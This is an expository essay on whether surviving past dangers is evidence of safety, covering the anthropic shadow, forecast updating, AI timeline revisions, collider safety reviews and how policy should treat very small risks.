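Suppose a thousand planets with equal, constant populations each go through a cold war. If the risk of extinction is 99%, about ten of them have people afterwards, and if it is 10%, about 900 do. Someone who starts with 50% credence in each risk, and reasons as if picked at random from people living after their own planet's cold war, is certain to be a survivor on either hypothesis, so their credence stays at 50%. This is the kind of self-sampling that made collider failures look like evidence of danger on the hundred Earths. But if they include the people who lived before the cold wars, the chance of living afterwards is about 1% if the risk is 99% and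 47% if it is 10%, so their credence in the higher risk falls to about 2%.

It is unclear how to apply the narrow choice to real planets. An alien might count as being at the same point in history as a human if its planet is equally old, if life there began equally long ago, or if its species has had language for as long. Crisford notes that Bostrom himself, in his book *Anthropic Bias*, rejected the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends too heavily on whom one includes. The anthropic shadow also fails by that standard.

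A defender might instead insist that people should never treat their own existence as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. Crisford tests this with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, fires it at his own head, survives, and has to play again. If he has learned nothing from surviving, he should be willing to switch guns for a trivial reward. But a player who plans to switch has only about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because he is certain to use the dangerous gun once, while a player who plans to keep the same gun has an almost 50% chance. One reader argued that survivors should use only the probabilities that apply among survivors, but later withdrew the argument.

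More recent work still disagrees about whether to treat existence as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that observers should not be surprised to find a world with life in it, but denies that this settles whether life is evidence for one theory over another. Its argument depends on rejecting the view that people must take life for granted from the start. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people should reason from all the evidence they have, in principle including every memory, while allowing that they could have had different evidence. Jack's evidence would then include the age of his species, as Thomas recommends. Neither gives a new reason to correct historical frequencies upwards.

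The older idea is still in use. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applies it to world politics. A commenter, Ape in the coat, compared it to saying that psychic powers granted by God protect civilization from extinction, and complained that people will believe in magic if someone gives it a new name. The complaint is fair if someone predicts that lucky escapes will continue because observers need them. Past escapes may show that a danger was small, but observers' need for them cannot make a real danger smaller.

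### Several coins at once

Thomas's argument shows that survival is evidence of safety, but not that it is always strong evidence. Its strength depends on how uncertain one was about the risk beforehand. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts from an estimate made just after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If such a crisis happens in 4% of years and has a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, the risk is 1% per year. Sixty-two years without nuclear war have followed. Someone who thought in 1962 that the yearly risk might be anything from near zero to several percent, with an average of 1%, would now lower that average to about 0.64%. Someone who was already confident that the risk was very close to 1% would lower it only to 0.986%.

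Dynomight suggests that people who say survival proves nothing may be expressing this kind of confidence. If a friend juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident and declares the hobby safe, one can reply that there are strong reasons to think it is dangerous, and that a few months are not enough to overcome them. This is a better reply than telling him that he wouldn't be there to say so if he had been killed.

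Survival is also weaker evidence when a disaster requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose someone tosses two coins in every round, and the player dies only if both land heads. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or one that always lands tails. If the player survives ten rounds, how likely is death in the next round?

If the player has never seen the coins, the risk has fallen from 6.25% at the start to about 0.46%. With a single coin and the same rule, it would have fallen much further, from 25% to about 0.05%. But if the player has seen each coin land heads, though never both in the same round, both coins must be fair. The risk is then 25%, even though the player has survived just as many rounds. Someone who counted only past deaths would badly underestimate it.

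This is probably the best case for the intuition behind the anthropic shadow, since a long and peaceful history can hide a large risk. But the effect doesn't depend on the player's death. If two heads instead opened a box with a diamond inside, someone who had seen each coin land heads separately should still give the diamond a 25% chance after ten rounds without one. People are misled when they look only at the final outcome and ignore how often each of its conditions occurred.

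Similarly, a million years without a giant asteroid impact would not make one impossible, as Ćirković and colleagues pointed out. The probability of such a gap is 99.9% if giant impacts come once in a billion years and 90% if they come once in ten million, so the gap is weak evidence about which rate is correct. It is weak only because the period is short, not because nobody would have survived an impact. Smaller craters and telescope surveys provide much better evidence.

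For nuclear war, the number of crises that people have survived may matter more than the number of years. Suppose the chance that a severe crisis leads to war is either 50% or 10%, and both are equally probable at first, so the initial estimate is 30%. Surviving one crisis lowers the estimate to about 24%, and surviving five lowers it to 12%. Sixty years without another crisis after the first would be good evidence that severe crises are rare, but the estimated chance that the next one leads to war would still be 24%.

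## Whether a forecast should change when time passes without a catastrophe

Sometimes there are no crises or near misses to count, and the only evidence is that nothing has happened. Suppose a woman predicted that a research group might finish a dangerous machine within a few years, and that the machine might then kill everyone. Ten years later, the group is still working on it and everyone is alive. She has to decide whether to push her forecast back. A friend tells her not to, because if the machine had killed everyone, she would not be here to observe it.

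### Ten quiet years

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. When the woman made her forecast, she thought the group was equally likely to have the right approach or the wrong one. The hazard rate was 20% per year if the approach was right and 2% if it was wrong.

A forecaster initially gives equal credence to two hypotheses about a group's unfinished project, one that it has a 20% chance of being finished each year and the other that it has a 2% chance. At the 20% rate, the project is still unfinished after ten years with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. At the 2% rate, the probability is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Ten years without completion therefore favor the lower rate by about 7.6 to 1, and her credence in the higher rate falls from 50% to about 12%. Her probability that the group will finish in the next year falls from 0.5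 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%, or 11%, to 0.116 × 20% + 0.884 × 2%, or about 4%.

Suppose finishing the machine would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 7 would prevent it for one year. At the start, the precaution is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of 11. After ten years it prevents an average loss of only 4.1, so she should stop paying for it.

| Quiet years so far | Credence in the fast hypothesis | Chance of completion next year | Buy the precaution for 7? |
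|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | Yes |
| 4 | 31% | 7.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% | No |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% | No |
| 20 | 2% | 2.3% | No |

She could have worked this out before the ten years began. There was then a 46% chance that the project would still be unfinished after ten years, so a plan to buy the precaution in the eleventh year if it was still unfinished would cost 3.2 on average. The chance that the group would finish in exactly that year was 1.9%, so the plan would prevent an average loss of only 1.9. Someone who refuses to change her forecast after ten years without a catastrophe would buy the precaution anyway, which is worse than not buying it even by the probabilities she held at the start.

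### What lethality changes

None of these calculations used the chance that the machine would kill anyone. If people would notice a finished machine whatever it did, a quiet year has a probability of 80% under the fast hypothesis and 98% under the slow one, whether the machine is deadly or harmless. Its lethality therefore doesn't affect how much a quiet year should shift belief between the two hypotheses, just as Jacob could ignore his dog's silence once he had counted the heads.

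Lethality does matter if a harmless machine would leave no trace. Suppose secret groups work on such machines, and the probability that one is finished in any given year is 20% under the fast hypothesis and 2% under the slow one. Half of the finished machines kill everyone, and outsiders never hear about the rest. From a quiet year, the woman can now infer only that nobody finished a deadly machine, which has a probability of 90% under the fast hypothesis and 99% under the slow one. After ten such years, her credence in the fast hypothesis is still 28%. If none of the machines killed, every year would be quiet under both hypotheses, so her credence would stay at 50%.

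| Share of finished machines that kill everyone | Fast hypothesis after ten quiet years, if people notice every completion | If harmless completions leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 12% |
| Half | 12% | 28% |
| One in ten | 12% | 45% |
| None | 12% | 50% |

In the last column, work continues after a harmless success. If there is only one machine to finish, and half of such machines would kill, the fast hypothesis falls to 38% instead of 28%, because an unnoticed harmless success early on would remove the danger from all later years.

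So the deadlier the hidden machines are, the more the woman learns from a quiet decade. Her friend's advice and the anthropic shadow would suggest the opposite. Secrecy weakens the evidence. When half of the machines kill, the chance of death in the eleventh year is 2% if people notice every completion and 3.5% if they notice only the deadly ones. A precaution that costs 3 would be worth buying only in the second case.

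### A one-in-a-million danger

Suppose again that people would notice every completion, but that the woman thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the machine would kill everyone. A loss of 100 would occur only in that case. Her friend insists that they can learn nothing about deadly machines from having survived, so he keeps the original 11% for the case where the machine is deadly. She lowers it to 4.1%. He therefore puts the chance of death next year at 110 in a billion, and she puts it at 41 in a billion.

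With a loss of 100, these chances give expected losses of about 0.00001 and 0.000004, so neither person would spend 7 on the precaution. He would buy it only if the loss exceeded about 64 million, and she would only if it exceeded about 171 million. Their disagreement affects what they do only when the loss is between those two figures.

If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and the precaution sacrifices the equivalent of seven lives, both take it, since he expects it to prevent 880 deaths and she expects it to prevent 327. They disagree only about precautions that sacrifice the equivalent of between 327 and 880 lives. When the stakes are small, the friend's mistake does little harm, because the ex ante loss bound limits his expected loss to a millionth of what is at stake. But if he reasons the same way about a machine he is sure is deadly, he will keep giving up 7 each year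 to prevent an average loss of 4.1 or less.

### Evidence that only survivors can use

Some people accept this arithmetic but doubt that it is ever useful. They point out that players who survive a deadly game can only learn that it is safer than they thought. Evidence that the game is too dangerous comes too late to act on, so learning from survival can never save anyone from a bad decision.

In some games, a player should lower her estimate of the risk each time she survives. Suppose a revolver holds one bullet and has either two or six chambers, which the player considers equally probable. She spins the drum before every shot and wins the same prize each time she survives. Her risk on the first shot is the average of 1/2 and 1/6, or 33%. If she survives, the odds are 5 to 3 that the gun has six chambers, and her risk on the next shot falls to 29%. After surviving five shots, she should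 be 93% confident that the gun has six chambers, and her risk on the next shot is 19%.

If the first shot is worth the risk, every later shot is a better bet, so she should keep playing. If it isn't, she shouldn't start, and then she gets no evidence. Her best policy is therefore the same as if she could learn nothing. This has little to do with death, since it would also be true if the gun were pointed at an antique vase and a bullet only ended the game.

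Her credence can change even if her best policy stays the same. A man who carries an umbrella every day doesn't need the weather forecast, but he should still think rain more likely when he hears a bad one. Slightly different games show that in the first game, too, only the belief changes.

Suppose the player refuses any risk above 25%, but someone forces her to take the first five shots. She would have declined to start, when the risk was 33%. If she survives and is then free to choose, she should accept a sixth shot at a risk of 19%, so her survival has changed what she should do. The woman with the forecast is in much the same position, since she did not choose to live through ten years of danger but can choose whether to buy the precaution now.

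Survival can also be useful evidence for a player who was free from the start, if the danger may be growing. Suppose a six-chamber gun starts with one bullet. After each shot, an assistant secretly tosses a coin and adds another bullet if it lands heads. Before the game, the expected number of bullets at the fifth shot is three, a risk of 50%. But players are more likely to survive four shots if the assistant has added few bullets, so the risk for a survivor is only about 44%. A player who accepts risks of up to 45% should therefore take the fifth shot, but would stop too early if they ignored the evidence from their survival.

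The player's credence may also matter to people who outlive her. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be harmless or to have an even chance of killing her on each toss. Before every toss she states her probability of dying, and a friend is paid according to its accuracy, under a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. After seven safe tosses, the friend earns the most on average if she says one in 258, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. If she treated her survival as uninformative, she would still say one in four.

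The strongest case for taking survival for granted involves near misses. Suppose half of a gun's chambers are loaded, and the bullets are either all blanks or an even mixture of blanks and live rounds. A blank makes a harmless bang. A player has heard six clicks and three bangs. If all the bullets were blanks, about half the shots should have been bangs. Among survivors with mixed bullets, a third of the shots are bangs on average, which matches what she has heard. If we consider only survivors, the evidence favors mixed bullets by about 5 to 3.

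But most players with mixed bullets do not survive nine shots. About eight out of 4,096 players with blanks will hear this exact sequence, compared with only one out of 4,096 players with mixed bullets. The player should therefore favor blanks by 8 to 1. The near misses are evidence about the danger, and she goes wrong only if she uses them but ignores her survival.

### When waiting brings the event closer

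The woman's forecast fell because each of her hypotheses had a constant hazard rate, but many projects don't have one. If engineers are certain to finish a bridge within the next twenty years, and each year is equally likely, the chance that they finish it in the first year is 5%. If it is still unfinished after ten years, the chance for the next year is 10%.

As time passes without an event, it can become less likely ever to happen but more likely to happen soon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bridge's funding is real. If it is, engineers will finish the bridge within twenty years and are equally likely to finish in any of them. If it isn't, nobody will ever build the bridge. The chance of completion in the first year is 2.5%. After ten years without a bridge, the chance that it will ever be built has fallen to a third, but the chance of completion in the next year has risen to 3.3%.

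How much a decade without a catastrophe should change a forecast depends on what each hypothesis implied about those years. If the project had to pass visible stages first, its progress through them is usually much better evidence than the fact that it is unfinished.

### Expecting to become more worried

A forecaster can rationally expect their forecast to move in a particular direction without moving it now. Today's credence only has to equal the average of the possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this in an essay about AI risk that he wrote after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. For example, someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise their confidence to 100%. The 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

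The woman's original forecast passes this test. There was a 46% chance that ten quiet years would lower her credence in the fast hypothesis to 12%, and a 54% chance that a completed machine would raise it to 83%. The average is 50%. If the machine is certain to kill everyone, she can be sure that she will be less worried in ten years if she is still alive. But this gives her no reason to worry less now, because the average has to include the 54% chance of an outcome in which nobody is left to hold the higher credence.

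Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect their evidence to move them towards whatever they now consider probable. So someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely should usually expect to worry less over time. But he describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign after one mile. He now puts his chance of dying at 8%, so he thinks he will probably survive, but he is 80% confident that he will see no sign and will then raise his estimate to 10%.

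A long car journey is similar. If there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled, the probability of an accident today rises slightly as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels. It then falls during the drive, as fewer miles remain. People who think that powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, may be in the same position as the man in the boat. They can expect to become more worried as it approaches and relax only afterwards, unless they can learn much earlier whether it is dangerous.

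A credence should have at most a 1/x chance of ever growing to x times its present size, since otherwise the average future credence would be higher than the present one. Someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 1% should see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%. The man in the boat is exactly at the limit, because his credence has an 80% chance of growing by a factor of 1.25. If the missing sign made him 50% sure that he would die, he would have to explain what else had surprised him.

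Carlsmith found that he had broken this rule. In an earlier report, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these imply that he would put the risk at about 8%, on average, once such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

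This method works only for people who trust their future judgment. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem more probable once the plane takes off. That person shouldn't raise their estimate of the probability now.

He also criticizes people who treat alarming events as evidence of danger but never treat their absence as evidence of safety. If an event would raise a credence, its failure to occur must lower it, though perhaps by very little. If the friend learns nothing from a quiet decade, he must also say that a machine finished in that decade would have taught him nothing about how fast the work was going.

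### How AI forecasters have revised their dates

People who forecast powerful AI rarely have to rely only on the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet, because they can measure progress along the way. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, then put his median date for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at 2028. By January 2026, after slower progress than the scenario described, he had moved that date to the end of 2030.

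The scenario made enough dated predictions that its pace could be compared with that of real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had more information than the woman did, because they could see how much of the scenario remained, while she knew only that the machine was unfinished.

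They then moved their dates earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They changed their forecasts partly because the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete was growing faster.

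The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

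Carlsmith's limit allows such a jump if the evidence was surprising enough. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. An observation with a probability of 4% can multiply a credence by as much as 25, so the revision was within the limit. But it does suggest that something was wrong with their model, and they are still trying to find out what.

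Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks many people are correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, after AI systems became much better at large software tasks.

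Larger panels have given later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AI was already advancing faster than some of the panel's other forecasts implied. The panel expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, but METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

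If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people should change their minds about these forecasts, but perhaps less than they expect. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two forecasts, one that puts the chance of such a researcher by the end of that year at 60% and one that puts it at 5%. Their credence in the first forecast would fall from 50% to about 30% if none arrived, and rise to 92% if one did.

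How much a quiet period should change a forecast also depends on why it was quiet. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments agreed to a long pause in early 2027, a quiet year would be very probable under both forecasts, so it would be little evidence about which was right. Similarly, if the research group was idle for eight of the woman's ten years because someone had cut off its electricity, she has only two quiet years to learn from. Her credence in the fast hypothesis should then be 40%, and if the power is back on, she should buy the precaution.

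## When public policy should count very small risks

A government that must decide whether to allow a dangerous machine cannot always wait ten years to see what happens. It can ask experts to calculate the risk first. Suppose they report that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that officials should not adopt this number as it stands, because it is the probability of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. As with the laboratory director's engineers, the full probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

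P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose experts argue that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. An official thinks there is one chance in a thousand that their argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility that the argument is flawed then adds one in a million to the risk, while the possibility that it is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

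A more precise calculation would not help, because the total would still be about one in a million even if the experts lowered their figure to one in a trillion. But if another team reached the same result by an independent and equally reliable argument, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be one in a million, and the total would fall to about two in a billion.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate as low as one in a billion nearly always raises it, because almost any other probability of disaster is higher. They are answering the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the experts overestimated the risk. The same doubt hardly affects a moderate estimate, and could raise a reported risk of 10% to 10.1% at most.

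Another worry is that, by this argument, nobody should do anything, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that they are right, and otherwise trusts the experts, should still raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

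Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, extends the idea from probabilities to stakes. He argues that if people are unsure how much depends on a decision, they should not dismiss high stakes just because one model implies low ones, since that model may be wrong. His example is a 1% chance of extremely high stakes, which is above most thresholds that discounters have proposed.

### How often scientific arguments fail

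The formula is useful only if officials can put rough numbers into it. Ord and colleagues started with retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

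Simple arithmetic also goes wrong more often than one might expect. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of these errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so the figures are better evidence of how common mistakes are than of how often they matter.

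An argument can fail because of its model or its theory, even if its calculations are correct. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

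No comparable statistics exist for the other unknown, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. When people find a flaw in a proof that a machine is safe, they have to fall back on whatever other reasons they have for thinking it safe, but the flaw does not show that the machine is dangerous. When physicists and their critics argued about the safety of two colliders, they disagreed mainly about this second unknown.

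### What the collider reviews relied on

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened, some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that might convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that such a disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small pieces of it lasted long enough, the collider could make them, and they carried a negative charge. The reviewers considered each of these four conditions unlikely.

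They also relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. For vacuum decay, they compared the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones whose effects would have reached us, and derived an upper limit of 2 in 10³⁶ on its probability. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that no official could adopt that limit as a credence, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly greater.

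Another group of physicists used the survival of stars to argue that the risk of RHIC producing strangelets that destroy the Earth was at most two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Kent also quotes a claim that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of two in a billion per year, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

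Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the limits from the Moon and the stars could fail. For example, the Moon's survival proves little if strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei, and only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues granted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions would invalidate these limits, but replied that the assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They had never considered the limits central to their case, which rested on the four conditions. They also declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, which Kent noted was a considerable change from an earlier version of their review.

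Their reply is a good one, because it concerns the chance of disaster if the empirical argument fails. Suppose the argument has a 0.3% chance of failing. Someone who gives each of the four conditions an independent one-in-ten chance would put the total risk at three in ten million, or 2,400 expected deaths among eight billion people. Someone who gives each condition one chance in a thousand would expect 0.00002 deaths. Both use the same cosmic-ray argument, so their estimates differ only because they trust the theory to different degrees. The second person should also worry that a single mistake in nuclear theory could make several of the conditions more likely at once.

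Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, took more care to prepare for failures of their own argument. Cosmic rays at least as energetic as the Large Hadron Collider's beams have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete runs of the planned experiments. But new particles made by cosmic rays would usually fly off at high speed, while some made by the collider might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The reviewers therefore gave several further arguments about black holes:

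- According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the collider cannot make any.
- If extra dimensions of space allow it to, the black holes should decay almost at once.
- If they don't decay, most should carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have left billions of charged ones inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.
- If they are neutral as well as stable, then either they would take billions of years to harm the Earth, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

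Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Ord and colleagues praised their layered approach but did not think it was enough. If the public would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues knew of no good argument for a number that low.

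A defender could answer that the layers are such an argument, since each one covers the failure of those before it. How much the layers help depends on how independent they are. Four of the review's five authors worked in the theory division of CERN, the laboratory that was building the collider. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that CERN had presented its 2003 safety panel as independent but never described the 2008 group that way. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the case for safety changed. Physicists gave assurances in 1999 that turned out to be substantially mistaken, relied in 2003 on black holes evaporating, and by 2008 used several arguments together. This history suggests that the chance of a flaw in any one argument was much higher than one in 10,000. But the conclusion survived the loss of arguments that once supported it, which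 is some reason to think that disaster was improbable even if the latest argument was flawed.

Ord and colleagues gave one example of a flaw that experts had missed. Reviewers of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had used the Earth's survival as evidence that the collider was safe. It had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected to that argument. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, Tegmark and Bostrom were the ones who were mistaken. Either way, capable scientists published a flawed argument about a danger to the whole world.

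Both colliders have since run without disaster. This is little evidence of who was right about the risk, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have done the same.

### Risks too small to regulate

Regulators cannot examine every danger as closely as this. Many of them follow the de minimis principle, which takes its name from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. They set a level of risk, disregard whatever falls below it, and analyse the rest. Official documents give levels such as these:

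- US food regulations allow traces of a cancer-causing animal drug in meat if they add no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.
- The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for cleaning up contaminated sites generally accept a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and take one in a million as the starting point.
- Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as the upper edge of what is broadly acceptable.

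The British level, a yearly risk of one in a million, is much less strict than it looks beside the American ones, because it adds up to about one in 12,500 over eighty years.

One way to set the level below which a risk can be ignored is to compare new risks with those people already run in daily life, as Buffon did with a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. Critics reply that everyday risks differ from place to place and that people don't ignore all of them.

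These levels are poor guides to catastrophes, because they describe the danger to one person. If a collider had a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying the Earth, the risk to each individual would be below all three levels, but the expected number of deaths would be 800. A regulator who wants to disregard such a risk needs a different justification from the one for traces of a drug in meat.

Naive discounting, described earlier, is the simplest way to build the de minimis principle into decision theory. Its results depend on how one describes the outcomes, which is a practical problem for regulators. Suppose one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of them the blue kind and half the brown, which are equally harmful. If the rule is to ignore probabilities below one in 15,000, a man who wants to drill into his wall must count the danger of asbestos. But if he lists the two kinds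 separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, and he may ignore both.

A probability threshold also treats some risks the same even though most people would distinguish them. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a slight chance of killing a pedestrian. Hardly anyone would get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery where one ticket means execution, even if there were so many tickets that the stranger's risk was lower than the pedestrian's.

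Some philosophers explain the difference with a second kind of risk, called normic risk, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need. A driver killing someone would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden faint, but the fatal ticket coming up would not, because some ticket had to come up. On this proposal, a person may ignore only outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, and should weigh all others by their probabilities. The man with the drill can then no longer dismiss the danger by dividing it up. "Blue or brown asbestos" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if he has to count the combination, he has to count at least one of its parts.

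The same feature prevents abnormal risks from adding up when they should. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any of them gives way. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would need a special explanation. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has a 33% chance of falling, but its collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support. Someone who is allowed to ignore the risk of each failure is therefore also allowed to ignore the risk of collapse.

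The 30-step argument about RHIC is an example of this. An error in any particular step would be abnormal, but an error somewhere is not very improbable. Normic risk may therefore explain why people are right to ignore the danger of a short drive, but it is a bad guide for officials reading a long safety report. It also doesn't support a numerical limit such as one in a million, since it doesn't measure risk by probability.

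### Extinction risk and small probabilities

Governments and donors must also decide how much to spend on preventing human extinction. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers whether people who ignore small probabilities can reject longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in the most important decisions. She discusses three arguments for rejecting it and thinks all of them fail.

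The first argument is that extinction is too improbable to count. Kosonen replies that the published estimates for this century are well above any reasonable threshold. They include at least one in a thousand for a catastrophe caused by AI that is as bad as extinction, and between one in 600,000 and one in 50 for a pandemic that kills everyone. The risk from a large asteroid is far lower, at about one in 15 billion, but tail discounters would count even this because extinction falls somewhere in the middle of their ranking of outcomes. There is a real chance that the future will contain so much suffering that it is worse than extinction, and a real chance that it will be better.

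The second argument is that the future looks too small if we ignore remote possibilities such as settling other planets. Kosonen tests this with a donor who has $10,000. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so the donor could save 2.5 people from malaria. The table shows how large the future must be for other uses of the money to do as much good, assuming a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

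| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk this century | Future people needed | How long humanity must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Making AI safer | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

Related species have survived for about a million years on average, so the second and third rows don't depend on very remote possibilities. But the reductions in risk are rough guesses. The figure for AI assumes that a billion dollars would reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk by 1%.

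*High risk, low reward* raises a further difficulty. A high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable, because humanity would probably not last long afterwards. If the risk stays at one in six per century, surviving this century gives humanity about six more centuries on average, or some 80 billion more people. The donation to AI safety would then save about eight lives on average, still more than the nets, but the one to pandemic prevention would save less than two thousandths of a life. Spending on pandemic prevention looks much better if the danger is temporary, which Kosonen notes may be the case.

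The third argument is that one person's contribution is too unlikely to matter. The donor's best chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in 10 billion, which a state discounter, who leaves out improbable situations, would treat as zero. Kosonen answers that the same reasoning would lead a billion missile owners, each with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, to let it kill everyone. Discounters can avoid that unacceptable result by considering what everyone's contributions could achieve together. But then they also have to count the donation, because a billion dollars spent on AI safety might lower the risk by one in 100,000, which is too much to ignore.

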